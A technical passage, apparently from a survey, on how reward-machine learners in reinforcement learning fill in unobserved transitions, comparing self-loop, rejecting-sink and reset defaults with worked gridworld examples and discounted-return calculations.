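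FlexFringe learns probabilistic machines, which assign a probability to each event in each state. To score a new trace, it follows the edges and multiplies their probabilities. If smoothing is off and the trace needs an edge that doesn't exist, the product is 0. Verwer and Hammerschmidt use this to find faults in the logs of a distributed file system. They train on 4,855 normal traces and flag every test trace whose probability is 0, either because it needs a missing edge or because it ends in a state where no training trace ended.

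This is a sensible rule for detecting anomalies, since the user wants to find unfamiliar behaviour. But it produces false alarms when normal behaviour is missing from the training set, which in this case held less than 1% of the normal traces. A reward machine with the same rule would treat an event as a failure because it was new. Smoothing, which adds a small count to every event, only partly solves the problem, because it gives the unfamiliar event a positive probability but doesn't specify the next state, which a reward machine also needs.

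In FlexFringe, a sink is by default a state that fewer than a chosen number of training sequences reach, not the rejecting sink of the sink default. The learner doesn't consider it for merging, although an implied merge can still absorb it. When only sinks remain as candidates, the learner stops and leaves them out of the printed machine, along with the edges into them and everything after them. Users can choose to print or merge them instead.

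The name "sink" comes from a learning competition, where sinks modelled behaviour that only negative examples reached. The current default treats rarely reached states as sinks, so an observed transition can disappear from the output. If the threshold for the two coffee traces were 2, the coffee edge and the first office edge would both lead to sinks, because only one trace follows each, and the printed machine would omit them. Raising the threshold protects the learner from weakly supported merges, but it turns rare observed transitions into gaps.

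### Reward machines built by merging

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credit Gaon and Brafman (2020) with bringing classical methods for learning automata from fixed traces into reinforcement learning. Gaon and Brafman learned acceptors, which classify histories as rewarded or unrewarded but can't output different reward amounts. By the usual convention, an acceptor rejects any history that requires a missing transition, so that history earns no reward.

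Wu and colleagues extend the approach to full reward machines. Because their agent sees only part of its environment, they also learn a transition machine, which predicts the agent's next observation. They learn both machines with the same adaptation of RPNI, a merging algorithm that accepts the first merge consistent with the data. The learner builds a prefix tree of labels and records at each node what followed each observation-action pair. Two nodes are compatible if every pair recorded at both has the same output at each. Pairs recorded at only one node don't prevent a merge, and the merged state keeps their outputs, just as it keeps the nodes' edges.

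Two preparatory steps fill some gaps by rule:

- If the designer knows in advance that a label never changes the machine state ("no event", for example), the learner deletes it from the traces. Once the machine is finished, it adds a self-loop for that label to every state.
- If a pair of observation and action always produces the same output, the learner removes it and later assigns that output to every state.

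The first step adds self-loops only where they are known to be correct, not by default. In the coffee task, it would add them for the empty label and leave the transitions for mail, decorations and a second coffee undefined. The second step can go beyond the evidence if the learner relies on a finite sample to decide what "always" happens. Suppose the agent has entered a certain room only before fetching coffee, and the reward was always 0. The finished machine would then give 0 for that move after coffee too.

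Knowing which labels to ignore made learning faster and more accurate in their test on a 25 by 25 grid with 10,000 traces. The full method found a transition machine with the correct seven states in 4,175 seconds. Without the first step, it took 65,728 seconds and found eight states. With 1,000 traces, the version without that step had passed 250 states and still hadn't finished after two days.

Wu and colleagues state no rule for any other unobserved pair. They prove that the method finds the smallest correct machine if the traces visit every state, exercise every transition and contain enough evidence to tell all states apart. The second condition rules out gaps, and the two coffee traces don't meet it because they leave five of their ten pairs unobserved. Wu and colleagues point out that the method can succeed even if the traces don't meet all these conditions, as long as the data prevent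 wrong merges. But evidence that distinguishes two states does not determine where a missing edge should lead.

Wu and colleagues' experiments don't test how a learned machine handles unobserved transitions either. The large grid has five events and a transition machine with seven states, which makes 35 state-event pairs to observe. Even the smaller dataset contains about 225,000 steps, so gaps were probably rare, and a Q-learning agent that used the learned machines reached the optimal policy. A general default would have helped little anyway, because the researchers sent each undefined transition to a random state when they generated the grid's true transition machine.

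They compare their method with one by Abate and colleagues (2023), who learn an acceptor by estimating the parameters of a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic model whose states the learner never sees directly. On a 4 by 4 grid, the merging method took 3.9 seconds and the hidden Markov model took more than 6,000. This kind of estimation looks for parameters that make the recorded data likely. If no recorded sequence could have used a pair, its parameters don't affect that likelihood, so, as with LRM, a good fit alone can't determine them.

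### Asking instead of assuming

Query-based learners avoid a default by collecting the missing evidence. The classic algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It makes membership queries, each requesting the output for one input sequence. L* stores the answers in a table whose rows are beginnings of sequences and whose columns are continuations. It treats two beginnings as leading to the same state if their rows are identical.

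Before L* proposes a machine, it fills in a table row for each pair of state and input. If the row matches an existing state, the transition goes to that state. If it matches none, L* adds a new state and makes further queries about it. L* has therefore queried every transition by the time it builds the machine, so none are unobserved.

For the coffee task, two continuations are enough to tell the non-accepting states apart: the office alone, and coffee followed by the office. From u0 they end with rewards of 0 and 1, from u1 with 1 and 1, and from the rejecting state with 0 and 0. Ten queries therefore settle the five open pairs, assuming as before that decorations break and that mail and a second coffee are harmless:

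| Open pair | First query | Final reward | Second query | Final reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u0, m) | m, o | 0 | m, c, o | 1 | u0 |
| (u0, d) | d, o | 0 | d, c, o | 0 | rejecting |
| (u1, c) | c, c, o | 1 | c, c, c, o | 1 | u1 |
| (u1, m) | c, m, o | 1 | c, m, c, o | 1 | u1 |
| (u1, d) | c, d, o | 0 | c, d, c, o | 0 | rejecting |

(The accepting state would also give a reward of 0 afterwards, but the transition into it would have given a reward of 1.) All five answers are correct, while none of the three simple defaults got all five right.

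The table could still miss a state that differs from another only under a longer continuation, so L* also needs to check whether its proposed machine is right. There is usually no direct way to do this, so practical tools run many test sequences and look for a mismatch. These tests account for most of the work. In a sample run on AALpy's project page, L* learns an eight-state machine for a text pattern over three letters. Filling the table takes 85 queries and 582 steps, and the tests take another 800 queries and 18,173 steps, about 97% of all steps.

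### Queries that an agent cannot carry out

A tester can give a program any input directly, but an agent in a grid chooses actions, not labels, so it has to find a route that produces the requested labels in order. Taken literally, the query (c, m, o) requires three events in three consecutive steps, so the coffee, mail and office tiles would have to be next to each other. The learner can allow empty labels between the events if it already knows that they change nothing. Even then, the only path to the mail room may cross another event, or random movement may make the attempt fail.

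Rens and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, use L* to learn a reward machine while the agent acts. They assume the agent knows how its environment works and lacks only the reward function, so it can compute the best strategy for answering each membership query. This helps when the queried sequence is hard to produce, but not when it is impossible in that environment.

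L* needs an entry for these sequences too, and the value the learner records acts as a default. Zero seems natural because the agent received no reward. Suppose the agent fails to reach the mail room after fetching coffee, and the learner records 0 for both (c, m, o) and (c, m, c, o). The row for (u1, m) is then 0 and 0, the same as the rejecting state's. The machine therefore treats mail as a failure, as it would under the sink default, but the recorded zeros make the failure look like something the learner observed.

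A mixture of real and invented answers can be worse. If the agent completes (c, m, o) and earns 1 but fails to complete (c, m, c, o), the row becomes 1 and 0. No existing state has that row, so L* adds a new state. It must then query every event from this artificial state, and each query begins with the same difficult trip from coffee to mail.

#### When failures are permanent

If the episode ends when a decoration breaks, the agent can't carry out the query (d, c, o). But once the learner has established that failure is permanent, it can fill in the result of every continuation without running it.

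Researchers have recently used this idea to shorten learning with L#, a newer relative of L* that keeps its observations in a tree instead of a table. L# also needs an observed edge for every pair of state and input before it proposes a machine. When errors persist, the learner can end each test sequence at the first error. If it reliably knows in advance which inputs cause errors, it can stop just before the error. Testing accounts for most of the interaction, so shortening tests matters more than saving a few queries in the table.

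Four of the ten coffee queries continue after a broken decoration. A learner that stops at the first error replaces them with two shorter ones, (d) and (c, d), for a total of eight. If the designer has already specified that decorations break, those two are also unnecessary, leaving six. An edge to the rejecting state then comes from knowledge about decorations rather than from a rule for every unfamiliar event. But if the designer also wrongly lists mail as an error, the learner skips the queries that would have exposed the mistake, and the machine treats mail as a permanent failure.

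## What does an agent do when unseen events leave the machine where it is?

Using self-loops by default means assuming that an event with no recorded effect has no effect. In the coffee example, a machine completed this way ends in the same state after (c, m, d, o) as after (c, o), because mail and decorations leave it in u1. More generally, if no trace includes an event in a given machine state, we can delete that event wherever it occurs in that state without changing the final state. Deleting it only shortens the sequence, which affects the return because of discounting.

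### Most events do nothing in most tasks

Assuming that unseen events leave the machine in its current state is reasonable when the labelling function names many events and the task depends on few of them. The Coffee task uses only three of the office world's eight propositions: coffee, the office and the decorations. If at most one event occurs at a time, 14 of the correct machine's 18 state-label pairs are self-loops. A hand count gives similar shares for two other tasks that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define in the same grid. CoffeeMail has 27 self-loops among 36 pairs. VisitABCD, which requires the agent to visit four locations in order, has 28 among 36 if visits out of order have no effect.

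In the Coffee task, two of the other four pairs advance the task, and in the remaining two a decoration breaks. A single goal trace through both states includes the two pairs that advance the task, so after one successful delivery, the default of staying in the same state can be wrong only when a decoration breaks.

The strict ball-touching tasks, in which any wrong colour means failure, reverse these proportions. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues train agents on both strict and lenient tasks in a box of moving balls in six colours. If the agent touches at most one ball at a time, 12 of the 14 pairs are self-loops in the lenient task of touching a red ball and then a green one. In the strict task of touching red, green and blue, only the empty label leaves the machine in place, so 3 of the 21 pairs are self-loops. The environment and the events are the same in both tasks, so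 you can't tell from them whether the default is suitable. Of the ten tasks in this environment, eight are lenient and two are strict.

The self-loop default assumes that every unfamiliar event leaves the machine in its current state. Rens and colleagues assume this only for a "null" observation, which the agent receives when it reaches an unremarkable place. This narrower assumption requires more knowledge. They assume the agent can tell such places from significant ones, and their learner has to find out what every other observation does.

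### A shortcut over the decoration

Suppose the agent has fetched coffee, so the machine is in u1, and two routes lead to the office. One takes four steps and crosses a decoration, and the other takes eight steps and avoids it. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted reward is 0.9^3 on the short route and 0.9^7 on the long one.

| Route from u1 | Value under the self-loop machine | Value in the true task |
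|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, over the decoration | 0.729 | 0 |
| 8 steps, clean | 0.478 | 0.478 |

An agent trained on the self-loop machine crosses the decoration and gets no reward under the true task. The shortcut doesn't have to be much shorter, since a seven-step route over the decoration would be worth 0.9^6, or 0.531, which still beats the clean route. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

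However, the agent doesn't seek out the decoration. If the route that avoids it is shorter, the agent takes that route, and the wrong entry in the machine has no effect. The damage therefore depends on the floor plan. With the same machine, an agent can deliver coffee safely in one office and break a decoration in another where a wall blocks the safe route.

The default does less harm when an unseen event would have advanced the task. Suppose the mail room also serves coffee, so the correct machine moves from u0 to u1 on mail. The self-loop machine stays in u0, and the agent walks past the mail room to the coffee machine. If delivery takes 8 steps through the mail room and 12 through the coffee machine, the agent earns 0.9^11, or 0.314, instead of 0.9^7, or 0.478. It still completes the task, whereas an agent that breaks a decoration loses the whole reward.

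### The loop needs a reward too

A self-loop determines the next state but not the reward, which is a separate function in the definition. The route comparison used a reward of 0 for the decoration. LRM also gives 0, because its estimate is 0 for any pair without visits. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the estimate for every label the propositions can form, including labels that never appear in the traces.

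Whether a reward of 0 is neutral depends on the rewards for other steps. In the coffee example, an ordinary step also gives a reward of 0, so the agent has no more reason to visit the mail room than any other tile. But many tasks penalize each step. Rens and colleagues attach a fixed reward or penalty to the null observation, and Toro Icarte and colleagues penalize a simulated robot slightly for the force it applies to its joints.

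Suppose each ordinary step in the coffee task costs 0.1, and the agent has coffee and is eight steps from the office. Delivery means seven steps at −0.1 and then a reward of 1:

−0.1 · (1 + 0.9 + ... + 0.9^6) + 0.9^7 ≈ −0.04.

Suppose the agent is in the mail room and no trace exercises (u1, m). With a self-loop and LRM's estimate, every step it takes there gives a reward of 0. In the office grid, the agent can stay on a tile by walking into a wall. Staying forever is worth 0 and delivering the coffee is worth −0.04, so the agent never delivers it. If the office is 20 steps away, delivery is worth about −0.73, and the agent would walk up to 13 steps to reach a mail room and stay there instead.

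In the true task, each step spent waiting in the mail room has a reward of −0.1, like any other step. Waiting there forever therefore has a discounted return of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, so delivery is better. Delivery would also be better under the self-loop machine if its unseen loops had a reward of −0.1 instead of 0. The loops lead to the correct next state in this example, so the error comes from the reward rule.

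### Rewards on edges and rewards on states

LRM stores a separate reward for each pair of state and label. Its reward machine is therefore a Mealy machine, which attaches outputs to transitions, while a Moore machine attaches them to states. Some recent learners, including *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) and *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), use the Moore format. Both represent the machine as a transition matrix and an output matrix, which they can train like the weights of a neural network.

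The format matters for self-loops because a Moore machine's reward depends on the state it enters. When the machine loops, it re-enters the same state, so it gives the same reward each time.

Suppose the coffee task also pays a bonus of 0.3 for picking up coffee. The goal trace (empty, c, empty, o) then comes with the rewards 0, 0.3, 0 and 1. A Moore machine needs two states for an agent with coffee:

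- u1a, which the machine enters on coffee and which pays 0.3;
- u1b, which it enters on the following empty label and which pays 0.

In u1a, the trace contains only the empty label, never coffee, mail, the office or decorations. Under the self-loop default, each of these unobserved events keeps the machine in u1a and yields another reward of 0.3.

An agent that stays at the coffee machine receives the coffee label, and therefore 0.3, at every step. Counted from the first coffee, this is worth

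0.3 + 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.9^2 · 0.3 + ... = 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0.

If the agent instead leaves at once and reaches the office eight steps later, it earns 0.3 + 0.9^8, or 0.730. It earns more than that in three steps at the coffee machine (0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 = 0.813), so it stays and never delivers anything. With the office eight steps away, any bonus above 0.9^7 · 0.1, or about 0.048, would have the same effect.

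The same bonus is harmless in a Mealy machine because the 0.3 is attached to the pair (u0, c), and the loop (u1, c) has its own entry, which LRM would set to 0. The agent collects 0.3 once and earns more only by going to the office.

Intermediate rewards like this bonus are common. In an example by Rens and colleagues, an agent earns 10 for obtaining a treasure map, 70 for hiring a guide, 95 for collecting the treasure and 180 for selling it. They use a Mealy machine, but in a Moore machine with self-loops for unseen events, the agent could obtain the map repeatedly and collect 10 each time.

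Some machines with rewards on their states don't have this problem. The general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues are Moore machines whose states output reward functions instead of numbers. Such a function can give different rewards for different steps in the environment, so a loop doesn't have to repeat an earlier reward.

A third format, used by Parac and colleagues, attaches the reward to the pair of machine states before and after the move, so all loops at a state share one reward. If the agent gets −0.1 for a step onto bare floor that leaves the machine in place, it also gets −0.1 for a step onto an unfamiliar tile, and it can no longer wait in the mail room without a penalty. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* and *FORM* (2025), a method for learning machines whose guards use first-order logic, use a simpler format. Their machines give a reward of 1 for entering an accepting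 state and 0 for every other move, so a loop always gives 0.

The agent's behaviour depends on how the loop's payment compares with that of an ordinary step:

| Where the reward sits | What an unseen self-loop pays | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| On each pair of state and label, with 0 for unseen pairs (Toro Icarte and colleagues) | 0 | Indifferent if ordinary steps pay 0; drawn to the event if they cost something |
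| On each pair of machine states (Parac and colleagues) | The same as every other loop at that state | Indifferent if ordinary steps also loop there |
| Only on entry to an accepting state (*FORM*) | 0 | Indifferent |
| On the state entered (Moore machines with numbers as outputs) | That state's payment, again | Drawn to the event if the payment is higher than for ordinary steps |

An agent that is indifferent to the event treats it like empty floor and encounters it only when it lies on the way. An agent that is drawn to the event seeks it out and may abandon the task to repeat it. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a hierarchical learner that trains a separate policy for each move between machine states. They leave out policies for self-loops because no optimal strategy in their tasks needs one. That assumption would no longer hold if a self-loop gave more reward than an ordinary step.

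#### When paying for a loop is harmless

Some designers deliberately reward an agent for self-loops, which are steps that leave the machine where it is. Toro Icarte and colleagues use reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In their coffee example with γ = 0.9, each self-loop gives the agent 0.09 before it has coffee and 0.1 afterwards. An agent that waits forever with its coffee receives a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0.

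These payments come from a formula that adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′, where Φ assigns a fixed number, or potential, to each machine state. In the example, Φ is −1 for the state with coffee and 0 for the final states. A loop therefore adds −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, while the delivery step adds 0 + 1 and pays 2 in total. If the office is eight steps away, the agent receives 0.1 for each of seven steps and then 2:

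0.1 · (1 + 0.9 + ... + 0.9^6) + 2 · 0.9^7 ≈ 0.522 + 0.957 ≈ 1.478.

Delivering is worth 0.478 more than waiting, exactly as it is without shaping. The larger reward at the end makes up for the loop rewards the agent loses by finishing. The Moore machine above doesn't make up for them, because it gives 0.3 for every loop and still only 1 for the delivery.

### What the default protects and what it cannot express

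The self-loop default has advantages when its reward is neutral. An agent that has fetched coffee keeps its progress when it passes through the mail room, or when a faulty sensor reports mail that isn't there. If the designer adds a detector for a new event, such as a printer, the rewards for existing behaviour stay the same, and the learner doesn't need new traces to learn that printers are irrelevant.

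The default also can't produce a false success, because the machine changes state only on transitions the agent has recorded, at least if guards match only exact labels. The coffee machine can therefore reach acceptance only through coffee followed by the office, whereas most of its possible completions allow other routes.

Self-loops also help keep the machine small, since in ISA they add nothing to the size of the program. Size matters because, according to *FORM*, learning a machine soon becomes unfeasible as the number of states, events or alternative conditions on an edge grows. A small machine also helps the agent that trains on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) links minimal machines to faster convergence on an optimal policy, and Q-learning for reward machines needs fewer updates per step when there are fewer states.

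The main argument against the default is that it can't represent a prohibition that never appeared in the data. If all unseen events are self-loops, the machine reaches the rejecting state only through a failure that the agent has recorded, and a competent agent may record none. Once the agent has found a clean route to the office, it can repeat that route a thousand times without adding any evidence about (u1, d), so the pair stays a self-loop.

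Precautions during data collection make this worse. If a supervisor stops the agent whenever it approaches a decoration, each of those traces ends before the decoration breaks, and the learner records them as incomplete. No decorations break during training, but the finished machine rewards a route across them when nobody is there to intervene.

The coffee traces include neither mail nor decorations, so a rule that used only these traces to keep the agent off the decorations would also have to keep it out of the mail room.

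## What does an agent do when unseen events lead to a rejecting sink?

The sink default treats an event as forbidden unless a trace shows it is allowed. In the coffee example, it sends all five open pairs to the rejecting state, so visiting the mail room or taking a second cup of coffee fails the task just as breaking a decoration does.

This assumption comes from acceptors, which reject any sequence that needs a missing edge. The convention is safe for people who draw an acceptor by hand, because they know which sequences it should accept. It carries over easily to reward machines, since Alechina and Logan describe a task's reward machine as a close counterpart of its acceptor when the task is written as a logical formula. But in a learned machine, a missing edge shows only that nobody has recorded the event.

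### "Not yet" and "never"

An acceptor answers no both when the agent is still carrying the coffee and when it has just broken a decoration. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, separate these cases with four verdicts from runtime monitoring, a field that checks the behaviour of systems while they run:

- Temporarily true: the history satisfies the task, but some continuation would not.
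- Temporarily false: the history does not satisfy the task, but some continuation would.
- Permanently true: the history and all its continuations satisfy the task.
- Permanently false: neither the history nor any continuation satisfies the task.

A rule such as "never break a decoration" is temporarily true until the agent breaks one. The coffee task is temporarily false until the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration.

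In a finished machine, a history is permanently false if no path leads from the current state to an accepting one. The verdict therefore depends on how the learner completed the machine:

| History | True task | Self-loop machine | Sink machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty, c) | Temporarily false | Temporarily false | Temporarily false |
| (empty, c, m) | Temporarily false | Temporarily false | Permanently false |
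| (empty, c, d) | Permanently false | Temporarily false | Permanently false |
| (empty, c, o) | Permanently true | Permanently true | Permanently true |

A machine that sends unseen events to a rejecting sink marks the task as failed after a harmless detour, whereas one that self-loops on them lets the task continue after a real failure.

Two small machines by De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate which tasks suit which default. In the machine for "a happens at some point", every label without a is a self-loop. In the machine for "b holds at every step", any label without b leads to a state that the machine never leaves. The strict ball-touching task from the previous section is closer to the second machine. A goal trace can cover six of its 21 state-label pairs: the three moves that advance the task and the three empty labels. The other 15 pairs are all failures, so the sink default handles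 them correctly. In the lenient task with two balls, a similar trace leaves ten pairs unobserved, and the sink default wrongly treats all ten as failures when they are harmless.

Some specification languages treat unlisted events as failures by design. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) builds reward machines from descriptions of valid event sequences. In one example, an agent that has moved north must next move south by the same distance. The monitor returns the same four verdicts under slightly different names. "False" sends the machine to a terminal failure state, while "Currently False" leaves the task open. Here a person decided which events the task excludes, whereas a learner leaves an event out because it has no data on it.

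### A safe route and a blocked one

The sink default fixes the shortcut problem from the previous section. Crossing the decoration now earns 0 instead of 0.729, so the agent takes the clean eight-step route, which earns 0.478, as it would in the true task.

Suppose the only way to the office passes through the mail room. The sink machine rejects the agent there, so no policy can earn more than 0. The agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, and further training against this machine cannot help. In the true task, an eight-step trip through the mail room would still be worth 0.478.

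If there is a way around the mail room, the agent takes it and still makes the delivery, but later. With a detour of 14 steps, the delivery is worth 0.9^13, or 0.254, a little over half its value on the direct route.

Reading the coffee label a second time can make the agent fail even on an open floor. An agent in the office grid stays on its tile when it walks into a wall, so it can read the label twice in a row. The first reading moves the machine to u1, and the second moves it to the rejecting state. If the coffee tile has a wall on one side, an agent that explores by picking one of its four moves at random has a one-in-four chance of failing on its next move after it picks up the coffee. LRM's extra constraint for compressed traces would prevent this by making coffee a self-loop in u1.

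### Failing on purpose

A rejecting state often ends the episode. In the hand-written coffee machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues, for example, breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward or penalty. This works because ordinary steps in that machine give a reward of 0, so ending early yields a total of 0 and any delivery yields more.

A cost per step changes the comparison. Suppose each step costs 0.1, delivery pays 1 and there is no discounting. A delivery that takes 12 steps returns 1 − 12 · 0.1 = −0.2. If an unseen event is one step away and ends the episode, walking into it returns −0.1. The agent therefore fails on purpose. Suppose instead that the episode continues to step 50 after a failure, and that each step still costs 0.1:

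| What the agent does | Return if the sink ends the episode | Return if the episode runs to step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the coffee in 12 steps | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Enters the sink on the first step | −0.1 | −5.0 |

Delivering after n steps returns 1 − 0.1n, and reaching a terminating sink after k steps returns −0.1k. Failing therefore gives a higher return whenever n − k is greater than 10, which means the office is more than ten steps further away than the nearest exit.

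A correct machine can create the same incentive, because an agent next to a decoration could break it to escape the step penalties. The sink default makes the problem more common because every unseen event ends the episode. In the coffee example, these events include reaching the mail room and getting a second reading at the coffee machine. In the true task, the episode would continue after the agent reached the mail room, and the agent would have no trained behaviour for what comes next because its training episodes always ended there.

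#### Letting the episode run on

Letting the episode continue removes the incentive to enter the sink only if steps there still carry a penalty. They may not when the machine supplies the rewards. LRM's formula estimates a reward of 0 for any pair without visits, and if someone adds a sink to a learned machine after training, none of the sink's pairs have visits. Entering the sink then gives a return of 0 over the whole episode, which is better than −0.2, so the agent goes there to avoid the step penalties.

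The continued episode also wastes experience. An agent that enters the sink on its first step spends the other 49 steps in a machine state where its actions don't affect the reward. If the only route to the office leads through the mail room, every policy returns −5, so the longer episode doesn't help the agent make a delivery.

#### Adding a failure penalty

A designer can instead attach a penalty p to the rejecting state. Delivering is better than failing if p is greater than 0.1 · (n − k) − 1. In the 12-step example, any penalty above 0.1 is enough. For this to hold for every delivery that fits into 50 steps, the penalty must exceed 3.9. Parac and colleagues use a reward of −1 for dead ends. With 0.1 deducted per step, that would work as long as the office is less than 20 steps further away than the exit.

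The penalty applies to all unseen events, including harmless ones. Suppose mail has no effect in the true task, but the agent's movements are slightly random and the direct route gives it a one-in-ten chance of slipping into the mail room four steps before the office. With a penalty of 4, the agent would walk up to four extra steps to avoid this risk, whereas without a penalty it would take no extra steps.

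Reward shaping can introduce a much larger penalty unintentionally. Parac and colleagues give each machine state a potential equal to the number of states minus its distance to the accepting state. No path leads from the rejecting state to acceptance, so its distance is infinite, and in practice they replace infinity with a large number. If that number is 1,000, the rejecting state of the four-state coffee machine has a potential of 4 − 1,000 = −996, while u1 has a potential of 3. With γ = 0.9, moving from u1 to the rejecting state adds

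0.9 · (−996) − 3 ≈ −899

to the reward. If the episode continued forever, later steps in the sink would pay back all but 3 of this, which is the same shaping total as on any other endless path from u1. But if the episode ends at the sink, the agent never gets the repayment, and a single visit to the mail room costs about 900 times what a delivery earns.

### When the sink pays like success

The code that Toro Icarte and colleagues released for reward machines has a version of the sink default. If a label satisfies no guard, the function that computes the next state returns the terminal state, and the episode ends. Anyone who writes a machine for this code therefore has to list its self-loops.

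In a version that one user tested, success and failure shared this terminal state. The code looked up the reward by the pair of machine states before and after the move, so entering the terminal state from a given state gave the same reward for failure as for success. The user computed an optimal policy for bringing coffee and mail to the office. The agent collected both, then walked three steps to a plant and received the reward of 1 for stepping on it. The office was nine steps from the mail room. When the user sent undefined labels to a separate failure state with no reward, the agent went to the office instead.

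The coffee example would have the same fault under this rule. If the agent were in u1, the mail room, a decoration or a second cup would each end the episode with a reward of 1. A sink therefore protects the agent only if the reward calculation distinguishes it from the accepting state.

### False alarms accumulate

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which events occurred. With noisy detectors, the machine can read an event that never happened. If it has no observed transition for that event, it defaults to the rejecting sink and can't leave, so one false reading causes a permanent failure.

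Suppose a false reading of an unseen event occurs on 1% of steps. The probability of at least one within 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

For a delivery that takes 12 steps, the probability is about 11%. Parac and colleagues allow up to 500 steps in the Coffee task, which would raise it to more than 99%. Keeping it below 5% over 100 steps would require cutting the rate of false readings to about one in 2,000. Under the self-loop default, these readings would have no effect.

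The 1% figure is not especially pessimistic, since it matches the coffee detector in the earlier example from Parac and colleagues. That detector has a specificity of 99%, so it fires on 1% of tiles without coffee. Once the agent has coffee, each false detection looks the same as finding coffee a second time.

#### Thresholds and beliefs

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of using a reward machine when the agent has only a probability for each event. Thresholding assumes an event occurred if its probability is at least 0.5, and tracks a single machine state. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every machine state, as Prob-IRM does.

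Both methods could soften a false alarm, but how much they help depends on how common the event is. A coffee reading is correct with a probability of 0.65, as in the earlier example. If only one of the 108 tiles has mail and its detector is equally accurate, a mail reading is correct with a probability of 0.48. Under the sink default, false readings have these effects on an agent that already has coffee:

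| False readings | Thresholding | Belief in the rejecting state |
|---|---|---|
| One coffee reading | Rejects | 0.65 |
| One mail reading | Ignores it | 0.48 |
| Two mail readings | Ignores both | 0.73 |

Prob-IRM ends an episode once the accepting and rejecting states together have a probability of at least 0.5. With a sink default, a single false coffee reading would therefore end the episode, as it would without any treatment of noise. Mail would require two false readings, which reduces the chance of a false rejection within 100 steps from 63% to about 26%. Thresholding avoids all false alarms about mail, but only because it also ignores real mail readings. If the event were a decoration instead of mail, thresholding would miss every failure.

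Belief in a rejecting sink can also build up without any detector firing. If each step leaves a 1% probability that some unseen event occurred, 1% of the remaining belief moves to the sink at each step and never returns. After 69 steps, the sink holds half the belief, and Prob-IRM's rule ends every such episode at that step instead of spreading the risk over episodes.

The calculation treats each reading as independent evidence, which can cause large errors. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot outside a kitchen it can't see into, where each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. Independent updating counts every step outside as a new chance, so after ten steps it puts the probability that the dishes are clean at 98%, although the correct probability is still one in three. With a sink default, the same error would accumulate in the rejecting state. If an agent stands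 on a tile where its detector reports a 10% chance of mail, its belief in failure passes 50% after seven steps.

#### What the experiments on Prob-IRM found

Parac and colleagues tested how well a learned machine works under noise. Their results include a case where some belief ends up in a terminal state, but they do not measure the sink default directly, because Prob-IRM completes its machines with self-loops.

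The agents had three tasks in randomly generated office grids (Coffee, CoffeeMail and VisitABCD) and three in a box of moving coloured balls. Each experiment used five sets of ten maps in the office, or five random starting arrangements of the balls. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first event the task requires was noisy, except in CoffeeMail, where both the coffee and mail detectors were. A positive reading from a noisy detector was correct with a probability of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. The agent always received correct information about whether an episode had ended and whether it had succeeded.

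Prob-IRM competed with three other agents:

- one with a correct hand-written machine, which also tracked its belief over machine states;
- one that learned its machine with ISA and took every reading at face value;
- one with no machine, which used a recurrent neural network to remember earlier observations.

Prob-IRM solved Coffee, CoffeeMail and all three ball tasks at every noise level. In Coffee and CoffeeMail it did about as well as the agent with the hand-written machine, but needed more training because it had to learn the machine first. In VisitABCD its performance fell at the highest noise level, which Parac and colleagues attribute to one difficult random seed. ISA did well in the office tasks with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones. In the longest ball task it failed even without noise, because the learning problem became too large to solve in the time allowed. The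 recurrent network solved none of the office tasks reliably. It learned two of the three ball tasks, but more slowly than Prob-IRM.

When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated detectors with trained classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the hand-written machine fell short of the best possible performance. The classifier for decorations was the least accurate, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed events and false alarms) of 0.59, compared with 0.94 for coffee. Detectors for dangerous events may therefore be the least reliable, which matters for any machine with a rejecting state. Longer tasks were also harder. When a positive reading was correct 80% of the time, agents could visit three locations in order, but they began to struggle with four and did much worse with five.

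A random agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee, so dead-end traces outnumber goal traces at first. When the learner didn't weight its examples to correct for this imbalance, the first machines contained only the edges to the rejecting state. They penalised broken decorations but had no path to success, and training was slower and less stable.

The test closest to false rejection used the Coffee task with noisy detectors for coffee, the office and decorations. Prob-IRM did better than the correct hand-written machine, which has an edge from its initial state straight to acceptance for a tile with both coffee and the office. No such tile exists, but the noisy detectors gave it a small probability at each step, and the belief in acceptance grew until some episodes ended too early. This belief grew more slowly with the machine that Prob-IRM learned. The harmful edge needed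 two events at once, whereas a sink default adds edges that need only one event to reach a terminal state.

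## What does an agent do when unseen events reset the machine?

Under the reset default, an unexpected event erases the agent's progress, but the episode continues and the agent can start the task again. This suits tasks in which an event can undo the agent's progress, such as the version of the coffee task where the agent spills its coffee at the mail room. A keypad lock works the same way, since a wrong key clears the digits entered so far and the user can try again. A rejecting state can't represent this kind of setback because the machine never leaves it.

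### Resetting the machine but not the environment

At the start of each episode, the training algorithms of Toro Icarte and colleagues put both the environment and the machine in their initial states. The reset default returns only the machine to its initial state, u0, which represents an agent without coffee. The agent stays where it is, still holding the coffee, and has to produce the coffee event again to make progress. If the coffee machine has run out, the agent can't make any further progress, just as if the reward machine had entered a rejecting sink.

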